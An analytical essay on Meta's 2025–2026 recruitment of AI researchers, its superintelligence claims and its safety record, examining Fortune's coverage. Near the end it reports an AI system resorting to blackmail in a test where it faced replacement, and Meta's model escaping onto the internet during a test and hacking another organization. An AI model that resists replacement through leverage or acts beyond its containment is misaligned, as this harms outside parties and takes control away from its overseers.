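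Altman, by contrast, said on the podcast that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, and later told staff in a memo that Meta "had to go quite far down their list" and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". But Zuckerberg credited Zhao in his own memo as a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that by late July Meta had made Zhao chief scientist of the superintelligence group. Those roles make it hard to believe that Zhao was far down Meta's list. The recruiting continued after that summer. In December, Chen said on another podcast that Meta had gone after half of his direct reports, and that Zuckerberg had hand-delivered homemade soup to researchers he wanted to hire, according to Fortune (2025).

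### Who left Meta and who stayed

Ethan Knight, a recruit to TBD Lab, quit within weeks, and two other recruits, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, left the wider superintelligence organization at about the same time, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). The Financial Times reported that Zhao had also threatened to leave.

Ruoming Pang, who ran AI infrastructure for Meta's new division, left for OpenAI in early 2026 after about seven months. OpenAI had pursued him for several months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. His vesting schedule is not public, but if his reported $200 million pay package had vested evenly over four years, he would have left with about $29 million.

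Pang's exit would show that money was not enough only if OpenAI offered him less, and its offer is unknown. The investor Vineet Agrawal warned in 2025 that anyone who joined purely for $100 million would leave for $101 million. In that case, money does motivate researchers, but rivals can also use it to recruit them.

Edgar Perez, a corporate trainer whom Paoli interviewed in July 2025, had predicted that recruits might stay for a year or two and then start their own companies. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11, did so in August 2026, after 14 months. 智东西 reported in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) that his team had by then released the Muse Spark model and image and video generators. Tulloch announced his departure in September. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed it until Meta launched its Muse assistant. Both men helped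 Meta finish a product before they left, which makes their exits less damaging than those of August 2025.

In June 2026, three founders of the security startup Virtue AI joined the division, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). By 2 October, Meta had parted ways with the team, and a spokesperson told Gold that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

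It is harder to establish who stayed. Wang was still at Meta in November 2026. In its August article, 智东西 named only Yu and Pang as having left, and Pang was not among the 11. That is weak evidence that most of the other ten were still at Meta then, since a short article about one resignation could easily miss less publicized departures.

In August 2025, Axios reported that nobody at Thinking Machines had accepted Zuckerberg's offers, but by April 2026 five of the startup's founding group had gone to Meta, according to The Next Web (2026). Luke Metz, another cofounder, followed that summer after a period at OpenAI. The early refusals that Das described were therefore poor evidence that Meta's money would not attract people. In January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Fortune (2026) that departures there had "more to do with money than otherwise".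 Fortune added that Google and Meta were offering stock that vested unusually fast, so people could sometimes turn it into cash within months. Fast vesting makes an offer more attractive, but once the stock has vested, employees lose the main financial reason to stay.

Other labs also lost researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published in August 2026, reported that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng had become the fourth Thinking Machines cofounder to leave within a year. Some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, and some feared that AI would soon automate their work and end their bargaining power. Researchers also cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to choose their technical approach.

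Goldman's argument therefore holds up better for retention than for hiring. Meta recruited more successfully than the newsletter's skeptics expected, and then lost several of its best-known recruits within about a year. But Google and Thinking Machines also lost prominent researchers, and without figures for each lab's hires and departures, it is impossible to tell whether distrust or low prestige made Meta's losses worse than theirs.

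### Effects on public science

Sanders and Schneier argued in Nature in February 2026 that such pay draws people away from universities, which do curiosity-driven research and can criticize the industry independently. They cited a 2025 paper that used nearly seven million publications to model which AI researchers move to industry. It found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two very different groups and does not measure how much the movement to industry has grown. The paper can also offer little evidence about the effect of Meta's offers, which were made in the summer of 2025.

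All 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo came from companies, so Meta was mostly hiring researchers whom universities had already lost. The harm to universities is probably more indirect. Goldman noted in her March article that the most sought-after scientists have historically come from academia, and Gentry described senior Berkeley academics who moved to companies and brought many of their students with them. Reports of nine-figure pay packages may also make doctoral students reconsider academic careers, even though hardly anyone will receive such a package.

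In their essay, Sanders and Schneier also argue that the spending is misguided even when judged by its own goals, because science is a team effort. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations consistently had more impact. This argument is less convincing as a criticism of Meta, which was hiring a whole team and buying computing power for it. They also give Google DeepMind as one example of a strong institution, though it is a commercial lab that competes for the same people.

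They advise universities to stay out of the bidding, raise pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, limit it for star professors, and reward public work such as maintaining free software. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with open data and open code. Its developers were not trying to match the most advanced commercial systems, so they had less need to compete for the people Zuckerberg was calling.

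## What Meta's memos and outside critics said about superintelligence and safety

### The June memo and the July letter

In the 30 June memo that named Meta's 11 recruits, Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta's vision was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Existing teams would keep developing Llama, while a small new group started on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

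In the full text, which Fortune published, Zuckerberg called Meta "uniquely positioned" for the task. He said its business could pay for far more computing power than smaller labs had, it knew how to build products for billions of people, and it led in AI glasses. He also said its company structure let it act with more "conviction and boldness", presumably because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Meta's money gives it an advantage over startups but not over its biggest rivals. Goldman noted that Microsoft and Google were also spending tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and that OpenAI and its partners intended to invest $500 billion. Meta was trying to raise $29 billion from private capital firms for its data centers.

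All four reasons are about whether Meta could build superintelligence. Zuckerberg did not mention safety or risk anywhere in the memo.

Zuckerberg did mention them a month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter dated 30 July. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see glimpses of "our AI systems improving themselves", slowly for now. Goldman's articles quote this line without the word "our", which makes it sound like a remark about the whole industry rather than a claim about Meta's own systems. Zuckerberg gave no example to support the claim. It deserved a follow-up question, because many safety researchers worry that AI able to improve itself could advance faster than people can check it.

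Zuckerberg's letter has two sentences on safety, which make up 26 of its roughly 600 words. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say what the concerns were. A TechRepublic article, *Mark Zuckerberg*, criticized the letter's "limited attention" to safety.

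The remark about open source mattered because Meta had built its reputation in AI on models that anyone could download. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can't take them back, and users can strip out the safeguards. Fortune (2025) took the remark as a sign that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to release openly. Meta also had a commercial reason for caution, because DeepSeek had used Llama to make cheaper and more advanced models, according to TechRepublic. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta would resume releasing some models openly, starting with Muse Glimmer.

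### Definitions of superintelligence

Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in either document. Goldman defined the term for her readers, but her definitions varied, and Fortune added another when it published the memo in an article it had partly drafted with generative AI.

| Date in 2025 | Definition | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 June | Could surpass the collective intelligence of humanity | Goldman |
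| 30 June | Greatly exceeds human ability in almost every area, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills | Goldman |
| 2 July | Performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks | Fortune |
| 20 August | Far smarter than humans | Goldman |

A system much better than the best human specialist in every field would meet the 30 June definition, but it might still accomplish less than eight billion people working together and so fail the 10 June definition. The 20 August wording does not mention breadth, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics but very poor at negotiation could arguably qualify. The 2 July wording is the weakest, because a system could meet it by doing slightly better than people at slightly more than half of all tasks.

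Goldman probably didn't change her mind between June and August, as the last definition is a few words in parentheses in a business article. But the differences matter for Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is in sight, because nobody can check it without knowing which definition he meant. The vagueness may have helped him recruit, since Goldman wrote on 10 June that pursuing superintelligence had become a common way for AI companies to attract talent.

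### The August reorganization and the advertising business

In August 2025, Wang created four groups within MSL, and their leaders all reported to him. Zhao led research, and Nat Friedman led products and applied research. Wang told staff by email that the new structure would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term".

Goldman argued that the goal was less grand than it sounded and that Meta's mission hadn't changed. She thought the company still wanted to improve the products that keep people on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where advertising brings in nearly all of its revenue. Advertising revenue had reached $46.6 billion in the latest quarter. She thought superintelligence would also help Meta sell AI glasses.

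She had first made this argument three weeks earlier in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025), a Meta article in addition to the seven from that spring and summer. There she judged Zuckerberg's pitch small compared with the sums he was spending and asked whether Meta shouldn't "at least nod to, say, curing cancer". She reused several phrases from that piece in the August article. Daniel Newman's comments to her in August fit the advertising interpretation, but she had reached it before she quoted him.

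Mike Proulx, the Forrester analyst who thought that Meta simply wanted the best models, told Goldman that superintelligence gave a company lagging behind its competitors "a North Star to rally around". But he also pointed out that Zuckerberg had called glasses "the main way" superintelligence would enter people's daily lives, which is some of the best evidence for Goldman's view. The two interpretations are compatible, because Meta could want the best models in order to sell advertising and glasses. They would lead to different decisions only if Meta had to choose, for example, between using scarce computing power for a research project and using it for a feature that kept people on Instagram longer. The four new groups aren't evidence for either interpretation, since both plans would need all of them.

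Zuckerberg published a much longer manifesto in August 2026. PPC Land pointed out that its 6,500 words never mention advertising, and neither does the 2025 letter. That is weak evidence, since few companies would dwell on advertising in a statement about the future of humanity. The plans he described are more informative. According to Axios, he wanted free or affordable access for everyone, paid versions that use an auction to allocate computing power, and a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. The private mode would deprive Meta of data that could help it target ads, and the paid versions would bring in money from a source other than advertising. Both would count against Goldman's interpretation, though in August 2026 they were still mostly promises.

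### Where Goldman wrote about AI safety

Goldman wrote very little about AI safety in her Meta articles. In her four articles from June and one from 20 August, she did not discuss how Meta would keep its models safe. In their long profile of Wang, she and Garfinkle covered national security and labor practices in some detail, but used the word "safe" only in the name of a startup, Safe Superintelligence. In her 30 July piece, Goldman quoted the letter's safety lines in a single sentence without discussing them further.

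Goldman was writing for a business magazine, and Zuckerberg didn't discuss safety in his memo. But that omission was worth reporting, and she could have asked about the safety framework Meta had published earlier that year.

Goldman paid more attention to safety when she wrote about other companies. In March, she wrote in *Inside the AI talent wars* (Goldman, 2025) that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety and to commercializing the technology. She also listed safety among the values that influence where researchers choose to work. In her 12 June newsletter, she wrote only that the founders had disagreed with OpenAI's "strategic direction", and did not mention safety as a reason for leaving.

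In Goldman's 25 August article on the retreat from AGI talk, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that some companies were explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". In the same article, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, said that Altman was playing down the term AGI to avoid regulation. He compared this to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

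The article has no evidence confirming Tegmark's claim about Altman's motives. Altman could have had other motives, since GPT-5 had just disappointed people and OpenAI's contract restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Adler's point is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on when such systems arrive.

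The retreat was also narrower than the headline suggested, and it didn't last. Goldman noted that executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled". Ten days later, she quoted Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark as saying the company expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027". By 27 July 2026, Fortune reported in a headline that Altman thought the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to predict or control, was "already here". Within 18 months, he had gone from confidence to doubt about the word AGI, and then to a bolder claim than his first. The terms executives use for their goal in a given month are therefore a poor guide to how close they are to it.

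### Does a hiring race make AI less safe?

Goldman did not argue in her Meta articles that the contest for researchers was dangerous. But it is an easy inference to draw from them, and it depends on four claims:

1. Competing for researchers speeds up AI development, which leaves less time to solve safety problems.
2. Labs under competitive pressure release models before they have tested them properly.
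3. The contest costs labs their safety staff.
4. When one lab lowers its standards, others follow.

The reporting supports the claims about releases and standards fairly well, at least for competition in general, but its support for the claims about speed and staff is much weaker.

Wang's email shows that Meta wanted to move faster. OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* reported that when Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI working toward human goals, and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time". But a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta slows OpenAI as well as speeding up Meta. Hiring raises the overall pace only if that person gets more done at Meta, perhaps with more computing power, or if OpenAI reacts by hurrying. Goldman's articles show OpenAI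 reacting with better pay, which is different from working faster.

Critics thought Meta had rushed Llama 4. In her 27 May newsletter, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it was not a frontier model. All three releases are reasonable examples of competitive pressure, but they came before Meta's hiring spree, so it can't have caused them. Meta then took until 2026 to release the new team's first model, so that release doesn't appear rushed.

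Some researchers did leave labs over safety. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) covered Adler's departure for Fortune, which also lists an earlier article by Goldman about a top OpenAI researcher who resigned because the company put "shiny products" first. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, saying that neither his employer nor its competitors were acting responsibly. These researchers objected to their employers' conduct, and none of them left for Meta's money. Zuckerberg's memo credited the 11 recruits with work on reasoning models, voice and image features, training methods and infrastructure, but credited none of them with safety work. The race may drive safety researchers away, but there is little sign that Meta was poaching them.

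Goldman's 27 May newsletter discussed Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where it was about to be replaced. Michael Gerstenhaber of Anthropic told her that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which its openness would put pressure on other labs to be safer. Goldman thought the backlash to the disclosure might instead teach other labs to disclose less. That August, after British lawmakers complained about Google's late safety report, Lord Browne of Ladyton warned of "a dangerous race to deploy" if leading companies treated their commitments as optional (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 the biggest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to a Future of Life Institute study covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

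Goldman's feature of 4 September, *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025), shows how competition can also reward safety work. It profiles a group of about 15 people who look for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's models and publicize what they find. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, told Goldman that companies known for safety help write the rules and get access to the most valuable contracts. Herb Lin of Stanford was more cautious, saying that the test was whether Anthropic would put national security concerns ahead of its business interests, and that nobody could know yet. Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta then, thought catastrophic risks were overblown.

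Goldman's 26 June newsletter was also about a former OpenAI researcher who wanted people to start "gaming out" AI's future, according to its headline on her Fortune author page. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of one such simulation and reported that races between AI developers were destabilizing. Players respond to a simulation's rules and its designers' assumptions, so the finding is a reason to take the worry about races seriously, but it doesn't measure what labs do.

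A defender of Meta could reply that recruits bring safety practices with them. Someone who has worked at OpenAI or Anthropic knows how those labs test a model before release, and Meta may have had more to learn than those labs did. A little evidence supports this. MSL tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a safety benchmark developed by researchers at Scale AI and the University of Maryland, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. The link to Scale AI, Wang's old company, suggests he may have brought the benchmark with him, though Meta could presumably have used it without hiring anyone.

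### Meta's safety record since 2025

In its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the longer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks in cybersecurity, in chemical and biological weapons, and from loss of control. Meta described the section on loss of control as new. The company also began publishing reports on its pre-release tests, starting with the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. This is far more than Zuckerberg offered in 2025, but Meta still writes the framework, runs the tests and decides whether a model has passed.

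The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 1.32 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | D | D+ |
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
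| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had both dropped below 1.10. Its new score was about half of Anthropic's 2.66. Meta improved most in frameworks and information sharing, which fits the documents it published that spring. Its F for existential safety is less damning because six of the nine companies got one and none did better than a D+. The institute is Tegmark's organization and has a position on how dangerous AI is, though it uses an outside panel of experts.

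On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gotten onto the public internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another organization on its own. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg a letter questioning how Meta contains its models and who approves tests with reduced safeguards. Meta's new framework treats both cybersecurity and loss of control as potentially catastrophic risks, so the failure was in an area Meta had said it was watching.

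OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed hacking incidents of their own the month before, and Anthropic has the highest safety grade, so Meta's incident doesn't show that it was more careless than its rivals. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in Fortune that the public knew about these cases only because the companies chose to reveal them. This partly eases and partly supports Goldman's worry of May 2025, because three leading labs were willing to publish embarrassing failures, but nobody outside can tell how many they kept to themselves.

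Zuckerberg's manifesto came out five days after Meta's disclosure. He told Axios that he was more worried about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about", and he argued against any policy that would delay American models by even a month. In a passage quoted by PPC Land, he reasoned that people's values conflict, so no technical solution can align AI with everyone's at once, and safety has to come from spreading the technology widely. But hardly anyone, whatever their values, wants a model to break into a stranger's computers during a test, and giving more people access to that model would not have prevented it. He also promised that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. That promise is more relevant to this kind of failure, though he controls most of the votes that elect the directors.
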